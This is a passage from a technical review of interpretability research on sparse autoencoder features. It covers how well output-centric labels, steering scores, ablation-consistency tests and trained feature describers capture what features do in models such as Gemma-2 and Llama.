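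$$0.546\,n \le 0.293 \times 500, \qquad n \le 268$$

At least 46% of the concepts were therefore missing from the average. By the same calculation, the layer 31 average included at most about 411 concepts, so at least 18% were missing there. Both limits assume that the filtered and unfiltered averages used the same steered texts. The number of concepts included could be much smaller. The scores at layer 20 fall at 0.01 and then jump at 0.1, which suggests that the last average may include few features.

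This matters more to someone who needs a particular concept than to someone looking for any features that steer well. If someone wants to steer the model towards legal terms and the only feature labelled "legal terms" fails the filter, the filter has saved them some time but hasn't made the steering any easier.

*From Input to Output* tested filtering by output score at many levels of coverage (the share of concepts kept). On 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2 2B, the paper's agent-based filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, averaged over all coverage levels. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filtering ($1.232/1.305 \approx 0.94$). This result makes the gain at layer 20 of the larger model look less general, although the model was smaller than in the original test and an average over all levels can hide a benefit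 from strict thresholds.

### Do better-labelled autoencoders steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared whole autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025). They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. From each autoencoder, they took 100 features, had a language model label each feature from passages that activated it, and measured how well the labels predicted which other passages would activate the features. They then steered the same features and scored the results with AxBench's method.

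Autoencoders with better labels tended to steer slightly better. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in a randomly chosen pair of autoencoders, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (tau = 0.54) and disappeared among those with several hundred active features per token.

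The result compares averages for autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled features within one autoencoder steer better. Still, the relationship is positive, whereas EleutherAI found a slight negative correlation. One reason for the difference may be that Wang and colleagues used the same label in both tests. A more precise label helps one judge predict activations and may also help the other recognise the concept in the steered text.

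They also propose another way to select features, based on how far steering changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. If that token's probability is $p_{\max}$ without steering and $p'_{\max}$ with it, the measure is

$$\Delta C = \log \frac{p_{\max}}{p'_{\max}}$$

The steering tests select features with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens become likely, so it doesn't require the projection to be right.

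| Selection | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score improved steering in all three models, by 71% to 80% over no selection, which supports Arad and colleagues' finding with evidence from new autoencoders. The confidence measure did better still. The table shows improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score, all smaller than the paper's headline figure of 52.52%. That figure appears to be the difference in percentage points between the two measures' average gains over no selection, about 128% and 75%. The researchers also tried several subset sizes for each autoencoder, some with only a few features, and kept the one that steered best, which favours subsets that did well by chance.

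The link between interpretability and steering reportedly vanishes after selection, with a tau of −0.07. But this figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score. If two autoencoders score 0.10 and 0.20 and selection doubles both scores, their percentage gains are equal, but the second still scores twice as high. Autoencoders with better labels could therefore keep their full steering advantage even if interpretability has no correlation with the gains.

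### Choosing features by their activations

Other studies test the common practice of finding features that are more active on one kind of text than another and then steering with them. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, several AI agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features worked as reliable steering directions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the features with the largest values on an activation-based score. The score had the opposite sign from the measured steering effect in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, where 50% is no better than chance.

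*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) gives more support for choosing features by their activations. It steers with many features at once and ranks them in four ways, for example by the difference in average activation between toxic and harmless text. The tasks were to reduce toxicity, change sentiment, and control which source the model relies on when sources conflict. On Gemma-2 2B, steering with features chosen by activation raised the success rate for reducing toxicity to between 71% and 74%, from 62.5% without steering.

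The exact ranking of features mattered less. Success rose quickly as the researchers added features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 mixtures beat the original top 100, although a few would probably do so by chance if the two groups were about equally useful.

Liu and colleagues think that autoencoders often split one concept into several features with similar directions, only some of which get a high activation score. Their method adds such neighbours to the set used for steering, weighted by similarity. It improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median 1.2). Because the method steers with a whole group of features, these gains don't show whether any single feature's label describes its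 effect.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide the best evidence that a good input label can be enough. They labelled features of Gemma-2 9B with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users mark their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum.

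On AxBench, features from several forums had steering scores close to the published LoRA score, but usually lower than those for prompting. Performance fell only modestly when the researchers selected features by activations alone, without the output score. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the gain didn't come only from simpler labels. Random features with Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in the original benchmark.

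These features are far from typical. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and the method keeps 50 pairs per forum, all for topics common enough to have at least 50 tagged posts. A feature that activates throughout posts about baseball, and almost nowhere else, is a natural candidate for making a model write about baseball, because text about baseball keeps using baseball vocabulary. The "primary" feature, by contrast, responds to a single word and promotes the word that usually follows it.

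## Ablation tests of whether a feature's effect stays the same

A single output-centric label suits a feature like the one for baseball, which promotes much the same words in any text. Other features may have different effects in different texts. If a feature promoted "apple" in one text and "car" in another, VocabProj and TokenChange would each still return a single list.

Researchers can test whether a feature's effect varies between texts by removing the feature from many texts that activate it and comparing how the logits change in each one. Liu and Deng ablated features with coherent token lists, but they tested each feature on only one text, so their results don't show whether its effect varies.

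### Why ablation and amplification can disagree

Removing a feature always moves the residual stream in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the feature's activation. The effect on the logits can still vary between texts, because later layers combine the feature with other information about the text.

TokenChange amplifies a feature in random text, where it is usually off. Ablation has an effect only where the feature is on, and the model may respond to the feature differently there. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 in one text, where each unit of activation raises the logit of "war" by 1. In a second text the feature is off, and each unit would lower the logit by 1. Clamping the feature to the same small value in both texts has almost no effect on average, but removing it from the first text lowers the logit of "war" by 4.

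If $g$ is the change in the output per unit of activation, the average effect of removing the feature is approximately

$$-\mathbb{E}[z_i\,g] = -\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, g)$$

In the example, $g$ averages zero, so the whole effect comes from the covariance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* estimates both terms for features linked to tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The covariance was the larger term for 17% to 52% of the features, depending on the setting.

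A feature's effect per unit also depends on the size of the change. The same paper compares the effect of steering with a prediction based on very small changes. When steering moved the residual stream as far as the feature's highest recorded activation would, the effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases. At five times that distance, it differed by that much in 65% to 74% of cases. Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest activation, so ablating that feature might have revealed little about the clamp's effect.

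Very strong amplification can also hide variation in a feature's effect. Once the amplified feature is much larger than the rest of the residual stream, the model produces similar text whatever the prompt, even if the feature's natural effect depends heavily on the prompt.

### The removal effect

Hoang and colleagues tested how much the effect of removing a feature varies in Gemma-2 2B. They used three autoencoders of about 65,000 features each, attached to the residual stream about halfway through the model. The first uses ReLU, the second uses TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations, and the third uses a related design called Matryoshka Batch TopK.

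Let $\ell_c(x)$ be the logits that the model produces for text $c$ when the vector $x$ replaces the residual stream at the autoencoder's layer. The removal effect of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = \ell_c(\hat{h} - z_i d_i) - \ell_c(\hat{h})$$

A negative number for a token means that its logit fell when the feature was gone, so the feature had been supporting that token.

Both terms use the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the original vector $h$, because otherwise the difference would include the reconstruction error. Suppose that replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ lowers the logit of "the" by 3, and removing the feature then lowers the logit of "war" by 1. Comparing the result with the original model would suggest that the feature mainly supports "the". The same error would appear in the measured effect of every other feature active in that text.

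The disadvantage is that later layers never receive the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If that part influences how they respond to the feature, the measured effect will differ from the feature's effect when the model runs normally. Adding the reconstruction error back in both runs would avoid this. Hoang and colleagues did so when they measured task accuracy, but not when they measured the effects of removing features.

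### Testing for a single shared direction

Each removal gives a vector of about 256,000 logit changes, one per token. Each feature has up to 64 texts, and if its effect is the same in all of them, the vectors all point in the same direction.

To measure this, Hoang and colleagues scale every arrow to length 1 and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b, \qquad v_c = \frac{\Delta_i^{(c)}}{\|\Delta_i^{(c)}\|}$$

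Here $n$ is the number of texts. A feature has a single shared direction if $C_i$ is at least 0.80, and the test requires at least eight texts. Three made-up texts are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Feature | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | $C_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | war −3, battle −4 | war −4, battle −3 | war −6, battle −8 | 0.97 |
| Copying | apple −5 | car −5 | lamp −5 | 0 |

For the conflict feature, the three pairs have cosines of 0.96, 1 and 0.96. The effect in the third text is twice as large as in the first, but the scaling removes that difference. The copying feature has a strong effect in every text but scores 0 because it affects a different token each time.

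The effects of a feature that fails this test may still have some structure. They might lie along one line but point in opposite directions, or fall into a few clusters. They might also be low-dimensional, meaning that a few basic patterns, mixed in different proportions, account for nearly all of them. For example, every effect might mix a change to country names with a change to language names. Hoang and colleagues call an effect diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions, and undefined if it meets none of their criteria.

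The cosine gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including tokens that the model would never write in that text. This makes the test stricter than it may seem. Suppose that removing a feature lowers "war" by 5 in every text, and also shifts every other token by about 0.05 in a pattern that changes from text to text. The squared length of the consistent part is 25, and that of the scatter is about $256{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 640$. The cosine between two texts is then about

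$$\frac{25}{25+640} \approx 0.04$$

The feature would fail the test, although "promotes 'war'" describes its main effect well. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a simple description.

### Stored facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer is the address where data is stored. A value-like feature concerns a stored fact, such as the country that Paris is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever words appear in the text.

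They looked for pointer-like features in four tasks:

- **Copying.** The prompt is a string of random words in which a pattern occurs twice. The model has to repeat the word that followed the pattern the first time.
- **Labelling.** The prompt gives each set of trigger words a label, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell". The model has to spot the trigger words in a new list and give their label.
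- **Rules.** The prompt states rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them.
- **Translation.** The prompt shows a few translated words, and the model has to translate another. This task is mixed, since the prompt sets the operation but the answer depends on stored vocabulary.

A feature qualified if it was active just before the answer in at least 90% of all examples, and about as often in nearly every group of similar prompts. Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each combination of task and autoencoder.

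These features clearly matter as groups. On examples that the model had answered correctly, removing the nine TopK features for the labelling task together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine control features with similar activations left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random groups. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although the drop was sometimes small, such as 4.3 percentage points for the ReLU autoencoder on copying. The controls can't match the selected features perfectly, because most features that were active as regularly would also have qualified for selection.

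None of the nine labelling features had a single shared direction. One was low-dimensional, three were diffuse and five were undefined. The results for all the selected features were similar:

| | Pointer-like, all three | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough evidence | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
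| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 (1.3%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

The 239 pointer-like selections include some features more than once, because a feature can qualify in several tasks.

Hoang and colleagues attribute the pointer-like results to the changing answers. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to raise different logits, so a feature that helps with both can't have one fixed effect on the vocabulary. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Two-thirds of the selections are undefined, and the diffuse effects could also arise because several features have the same function, in which case removing one may change the logits only slightly and haphazardly. The scaling then gives these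 changes the same weight as large ones, since Hoang and colleagues keep every effect above numerical zero. The accuracy test does track the right answer, but it removed whole groups of features, so it doesn't show what each feature contributes.

The search for value-like features used prompts about cities. Replacing the values of the right features in a prompt about Paris with their values from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model name Japan as the country, without changing its answers about language or continent. A training procedure searched for the smallest set of features that achieves this. In the ReLU autoencoder, it selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total. These are unlikely to all be about countries, and 40% of them had fewer than eight usable texts. Some of the value-like features may therefore have little to do with the stored fact.

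With that caution, value-like features were low-dimensional far more often than pointer-like ones. Removing a feature for France might raise "Japan" after one prompt and "Spanish" after another, and a small set of such patterns could cover most of its effects. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough evidence, 25 (0.2%) had a single direction, compared with 3 of 239 pointer-like selections (1.3%). Three cases are too few for a firm comparison.

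These results may not apply to other layers, because Hoang and colleagues tested only one layer of one model. A feature in the last layer acts on the logits almost directly, so its effect can vary little. If a feature is halfway through the model, many later layers can still change its effect. Single directions may therefore be much more common near the output.

### Tracking the right answer

A feature with scattered effects on the vocabulary may still affect the right answer consistently. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* measures only the log-probability of the right answer, in four models and eleven tasks. It also tests whether gradients can predict the effect of an ablation. The gradient on a prompt is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the residual stream changes. Multiplying it by the planned edit predicts the ablation's effect on that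 prompt.

When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varies with the output across prompts were correct in only 17% to 35% of cases. This accuracy is below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The activity-based method uses the feature's activity only at the last position before the answer, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

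In one example, Gemma-2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that an activation-based importance score ranked first barely changes this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The example was picked after the main analysis to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

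Using gradients could take much less computation than ablation to check how consistent a feature's effect is. Ablation needs a separate run for each feature in each text, whereas one backward pass gives predictions for every feature active in a text. These predictions describe small changes, so they suit natural activations better than strong steering.

### Features for a single token

A feature's effect should be easiest to describe when the feature responds to only one token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested such features in nearly every layer of five models and in one layer of GPT-2. They removed each feature wherever it was active in a sample of web text and measured the average change in the logit of its token.

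In 178 of 208 layer tests across the five models, removing a feature lowered that logit significantly more than removing control features did. But the effects were often small. The average change was −0.52 for numbers, −0.22 for function words and −0.06 for content nouns, which made up about half of the features. Only 13% of the features for content nouns changed their token's logit by more than 0.1.

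Small effects are unsurprising here, because the test measures the token the feature responds to, which is seldom the one it promotes. Such a test would miss the main effect of Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature. The results are also averages over all the positions where a feature is active, so they show that removal usually hurts prediction of the token, but not that the effect is the same size in every text.

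The kind of damage depends on the layer. In Gemma-2 2B with Gemma Scope autoencoders, removal lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But early removals disrupted the layers after them more. When Cho and colleagues added up the changes in those layers' logit-lens readings, the total was 4 to 16 times as large for early removals as for late ones, depending on the model and autoencoder.

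Cho and colleagues also argue that the result depends on the family of autoencoders. After removing each feature, they checked whether the token's rank in the logit lens at the same layer stayed within twice its old value. It stayed within that range for 96% to 98% of features in Llama Scope autoencoders, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2. They conclude that other features can stand in for a missing Llama Scope feature.

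However, Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models. They also chose features whose decoder directions matched a token's embedding, while the logit lens uses the unembedding, which is a separate matrix in Llama. Removing such a direction may therefore leave the token's rank unchanged even if no other feature takes over. Comparisons within one model are more reliable, but the gap between autoencoder families varied. On Gemma-3 1B, the rank held for 91% of Gemma Scope features and 68% of features from another family, while on Gemma-2 2B the figures were 71% and 68%. Repeating an ablation test after switching autoencoders would still be sensible.

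### Misleading ablation results

Ablating a feature can have a large effect because of how the autoencoder divides reconstruction among its features, rather than because of what that feature represents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which one direction accounts for most of the variance in the residual stream. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction from several features that each point slightly away from it, as long as their deviations cancel.

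For example, take two features with decoder directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), both with an activation of 10. Their contributions sum to (20, 0). Removing the first leaves (10, −5), so the second dimension falls from 0 to −5. If later layers use that dimension for birds, words about birds become less likely. A label based on this ablation would then mention birds, even though the text has nothing to do with them.

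When Delisle and Tan retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder from a different random start, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that points away from the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, which fits the explanation that removal breaks a cancellation. Gemma-2 2B is less affected, and 87% of its top 50 features recurred. This problem is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of Hoang and colleagues' results, but anyone repeating their test on GPT-2 would need to rule it out.

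The opposite error is to conclude from a zero ablation effect that a feature can't influence the output. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy model with known concepts, then matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction. A match was "causally inert" if the feature never activated when the concept was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 matches (77%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a good one.

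The paper's abstract says that up to 77% of features passing a standard similarity threshold of 0.90 were inert, but the main text identifies only one of the 17 as passing it. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter controls on randomness, 3 of 18 matches above the threshold were inert in the poorly trained autoencoder and 2 of 22 were inert in the good one. Only 7 of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small had a match, even with a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 was inert, which is not enough to estimate a rate for real models.

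The five inert matches in the repeated toy experiment are more informative than the percentages. In each case, the model had stored two concepts as opposite directions on the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for both. The feature activated for one concept and stayed at zero for the other, because activations can't be negative, so ablating it did nothing when only the second concept was present. But clamping it to a negative value raised the second concept's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average of the other outputs.

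A label based on this steering would describe an effect the feature never has on its own. The negative clamps in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test create the same risk.

### Labels for effects that depend on context

A list of promoted tokens is the wrong kind of description for a copying feature. Averaged over many texts, the list would mix "apple", "car" and "lamp" with noise, and an explainer might wrongly label the feature "everyday objects". A better label would be "repeats the token that followed this word earlier in the text", because a reader can learn from it what the feature does and where in the text to find the affected token. To write this label, an explainer needs several texts, each with its own logit changes, instead of one averaged list.

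This kind of label also makes predictions that ablation can check. For each text $c$, the label picks out a token $t(c)$ that the feature should support. A researcher can compare it with another word from the same text, $u(c)$, that the feature should not affect:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \left(\Delta^{(c)}_{u(c)} - \Delta^{(c)}_{t(c)}\right)$$

If $R$ is well above zero, removing the feature lowers the predicted token more than the comparison word. In the earlier example, removal lowers "apple", "car" and "lamp" by 5 each. If the comparison words don't change, $R$ is 5, even though the average cosine is 0. Because $u(c)$ comes from the same text, a feature that simply promotes any word the text has already used should not get a high $R$.

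A value-like feature with a few kinds of effect needs a conditional label, such as "supports 'France' when the text asks for a country and 'French' when it asks for a language". If no short rule predicts the changes, a label saying that the effect varies is more accurate than one naming a theme from the averaged list.

A correct label of this kind would often fail existing tests of output-centric labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp each feature after openings such as "We" and "I think", which contain almost nothing for a copying feature to copy.

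## Training a model to describe a feature from its decoder direction

A researcher can insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model's residual stream, in the middle of a prompt, and have the model write what the direction means. Other methods first turn the feature into text for an explainer model to read, such as activating texts, token lists or tables of logit changes.

### Asking an untrained model

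*Patchscopes* (2024) set out the general method of taking a vector from one place in a model, inserting it into a different prompt, possibly at another layer or in another model, and reading the text that results. The logit lens is a special case. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues applied the method to features of Google's Gemma 2B. They prompt the model for the meaning of the word "X" and, in an early layer, replace the residual stream at the position of "X" with the decoder direction multiplied by a chosen scale. The model then completes the definition.

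The model gives contradictory definitions if the scale is too low, and definitions so generic that they would fit almost any word if it is too high. The best scale differs between features, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature and ranked them automatically.

A judge model found that the three top-ranked explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for about 54% of features. The researchers then manually reviewed 100 of the disagreements. Under a lenient standard, only the new explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. Much of the difference came from features like one that activates on the word "compile", for which the model explained what compiling is without naming the word. The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples.

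### Training on existing labels

*SAEVerbalizer* trains the model for this task, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". Let $h_s$ be the residual stream at position $s$ of the prompt's last four tokens. The method adds the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ at each of these positions:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}, \qquad \bar{n} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\|h_s\|$$

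Dividing by $\|d_i\|$ removes differences in length between features, and multiplying by $\bar{n}$ scales the added vector to the size of the residual stream. With the default $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\bar{n} = 100$, the added vector has length 20. After training, the strength $\alpha$ matters much less than it did for Kharlapenko and colleagues. Any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 gave about the same results, and only 0.01 was clearly too weak.

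The researchers insert the direction at the layer its autoencoder was trained on. They freeze that layer and all earlier ones, which keeps the direction's meaning fixed. They train the later layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding on 12,000 to 48,000 decoder directions, each paired with its Neuronpedia label.

Those labels needed heavy filtering. In a random sample of 200 features from one autoencoder, the top activating texts had no coherent pattern for 155, and only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label. The researchers therefore used a judge model to keep only features with consistent activating texts and a specific label that matched those texts. The test features passed the same kind of filter, so the results apply to features that activating texts already describe well.

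For each test feature, a judge model uses another prompt to compare the new label with the Neuronpedia label. The table shows how often the two labels agreed on 1,000 features that passed the strictest filter. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Gemma 3 model | Layer | Layers after it | 12,000 labels | 24,000 | 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7 | 18 | 14.6% | 14.7% | – |
| 1B | 13 | 12 | 17.1% | – | – |
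| 1B | 17 | 8 | 8.6% | 8.0% | – |
| 1B | 22 | 3 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 4B | 9 | 24 | 35.2% | 39.4% | – |
| 4B | 17 | 16 | 30.4% | – | – |
| 4B | 22 | 11 | 20.6% | 24.4% | – |
| 4B | 29 | 4 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 27B | 16 | 45 | 49.2% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| 27B | 31 | 30 | 39.6% | – | – |
| 27B | 40 | 21 | 37.1% | 43.9% | – |
| 27B | 53 | 8 | 20.2% | 24.5% | – |

Without training, the 27B model scored 1.2% at layer 16. Training on 1,500 labels raised this to 41.3%, so most of the ability comes from a small amount of data. The trained model also reached 65.9% agreement on a second, smaller autoencoder for the same layer without further training.

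To describe a smaller model's features with the 27B model's describer, the researchers train an adapter, a matrix $W$ and an offset that convert the smaller model's residual stream into the 27B model's. They fit it on vectors from running both models on the same unlabelled text. A decoder direction is a change in the residual stream, so the offset cancels and the converted direction is $W d_i$. For the 1B model's layer 7, the adapter and the 27B describer reached 17.4%, slightly above the 14.7% of the 1B model's own describer. For the 4B model's layer 9, they reached 32.1%, below the 39.4% of the 4B model's own describer.

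### What agreement with the labels measures

The describer receives the direction that the feature writes into the model, but its labels may not describe the feature's effect, because both its training labels and the labels it is tested against come from activating texts. For example, the decoder direction of Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature promotes "s", but the feature's activating texts would give it the label "apostrophes". A describer trained on such pairs learns to answer "apostrophes" when given a direction that promotes "s". This answer would match the reference label but leave out the effect.

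High agreement shows that the decoder direction carries information about the feature's inputs, which is expected because training fits the direction to the residual stream where the feature is active. But agreement doesn't show whether the label describes the feature's inputs or what the feature changes in the output. The judge also accepts labels with "a strong direct logical/contextual association", so it might count "the letter s" as agreeing with "apostrophes".

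Some of the labels seem to include a word that would follow the activating token. For a feature that activates on "lively", the describer wrote "lively atmosphere", and for one that activates on "utmost", it wrote "utmost importance". The feature might promote the second word, or the language model might just be completing a common phrase. Steering the two features would help determine which explanation is right.

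The researchers also inserted two directions at once, each at half strength. Combining a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee produced the label "love of coffee", and combining one for river names with one for overflowing produced "river overflow". Reversing a direction usually produced a related label instead of an opposite one. For example, "lessons learned" became "lesson plan".

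These examples were selected, but the reversals help show whether a label describes a direction's effects. Reversing a direction reverses its direct effect on every logit, so if the "lessons learned" feature promotes "lesson", the reversed direction suppresses it. The describer still wrote about lessons when given the reversed direction. In this case, the label seems to reflect what the direction is associated with rather than which tokens it makes more likely.

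Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that a describer can do better than the labels it learned from, at least at describing which inputs activate a feature. They kept the language model frozen and trained only a small adapter that rescales the decoder direction and adds a fixed vector $b$ to it. For Llama-3.1 8B, this adapter has 4,097 parameters. With Llama-3.3 70B and a slightly larger adapter, 69.7% of the texts written from the adapter's labels activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the original labels. The figure rose to 60.4% when each original label came with five paraphrases to choose from, which is the fairer comparison because the adapter also had six attempts.

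Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. If one label is wrong about code and another about verbs, the errors can average out over thousands of features. But all the labels leave out the feature's effect, and averaging won't remove an error they share. Pepper and colleagues also report that $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels' wording. Since $b$ is the same for every feature, most of that improvement comes from learning what labels generally look like.

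*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that helps show how much a describer gets from the direction itself. The baseline gives each new Llama-3.1 8B feature the label of the most similar feature in the training set. These labels scored 58.5 out of 100 for similarity to the Neuronpedia labels, compared with 76.2 for a trained describer and 40.1 for an untrained one. *SAEVerbalizer* doesn't include this baseline, so some of its agreement may also come from reusing the labels of similar features.

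A related problem affects models trained to answer arbitrary questions about another model's internal activity, as in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such a model can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer from the text alone. Similarly, a feature describer could guess typical activating texts from the direction and summarise them. Its labels would then be much like MaxAct labels, but produced without searching a corpus.

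### A describer rewarded for activations

*SAEExplainer* provides some direct evidence about outputs because it applies Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test to labels from a trained describer. Training starts from Neuronpedia labels. The describer then writes six candidate labels per feature, and another model writes four texts from each label. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer for further training. No step rewards a correct description of the feature's effect.

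The labels nevertheless passed the output test more often than Neuronpedia's default labels in all six layers tested, by 4 to 15 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, for example, the pass rates were 71.0% and 62.7%. Their pass rate was between 2 points lower and 8 points higher than that of the best alternative in each layer, which was often a Neuronpedia label written by a stronger model. Each score comes from 300 features and has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a single layer is weak evidence.

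Better input labels can therefore help somewhat with outputs, but optimising them harder may not. In layer 12 of Gemma-2 9B, the researchers varied the number of candidate labels from two to ten. With more candidates, the final labels were better at producing activating texts but worse on the output test. The researchers think that selecting for the highest activation favours labels that name a specific trigger and lose the feature's broader meaning.

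### Why late layers do worse

In *SAEVerbalizer*, agreement with the reference labels falls steeply towards the last layers of each model. One hypothesis is that features in these layers are oriented towards the output, as Arad and colleagues' scores suggest. The describer might then be describing what the feature promotes, while the reference label describes what activates it, so the judge would mark the description wrong.

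The paper suggests a simpler reason, that the model has fewer layers left to turn a direction into words when the direction is inserted late. The table fits this well. With 12,000 labels, the 4B model scored 20.6% with 11 layers left, and the much larger 27B model scored 20.2% with 8 left. But the number of layers left is also the feature's distance from the output, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

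*SAEExplainer* inserts every direction after the describer's second layer, whichever layer the feature comes from, so nearly all of the describer's layers can process it. For features 70% and 90% of the way through Gemma-2 9B, its labels passed the input test more than 80% of the time. Directions from late layers evidently carry plenty of information about inputs, which favours the simpler explanation. However, the comparison is loose because the models differ and the input test is easy to pass.

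The same labels did worst on the output test at 90% depth, even though late features act on the logits more directly and VocabProj describes them better than early ones. The reason may be that the describer has learned to name the inputs that activate a feature, which are a poorer guide to the feature's effect on the output in late layers.

The hypothesis could be tested directly by running the output test on late-layer features where the describer's label disagrees with the reference label. Both labels would be tested, along with an unrelated feature's label as a control. If the describer is naming the features' effects, its labels should pass more often than the reference labels, and by a wider margin in late layers than in early ones. If it is just failing, its labels should do about as well as the control.

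### Training on causal effects

Researchers could train an explainer model on effects so that it learns to describe them. Li and colleagues did this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another prompt. For instance, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but, at one token position, insert the vector from "Rome is the capital of" across a block of eight or nine layers. Each prompt lists a few possible answers. The explainer model receives the text, the position, the layers and the inserted vector, and has to predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

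The table shows how often the whole prediction was right:

| Explainer | Explaining Qwen3-8B | Explaining Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained Llama-3.1 8B | 54.1% | 48.6% |
| The model itself, untrained | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| The model itself, trained without the inserted vector | 59.9% | 45.2% |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. In a second task, Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. It was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

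However, the last row of the table shows that the explainer lost only about four points without the inserted vector, so most of its success came from the rest of the prompt. The position alone can reveal part of the answer. For example, in the training data for Llama, one group of answer-option tokens contained only cases where the patch changed the output.

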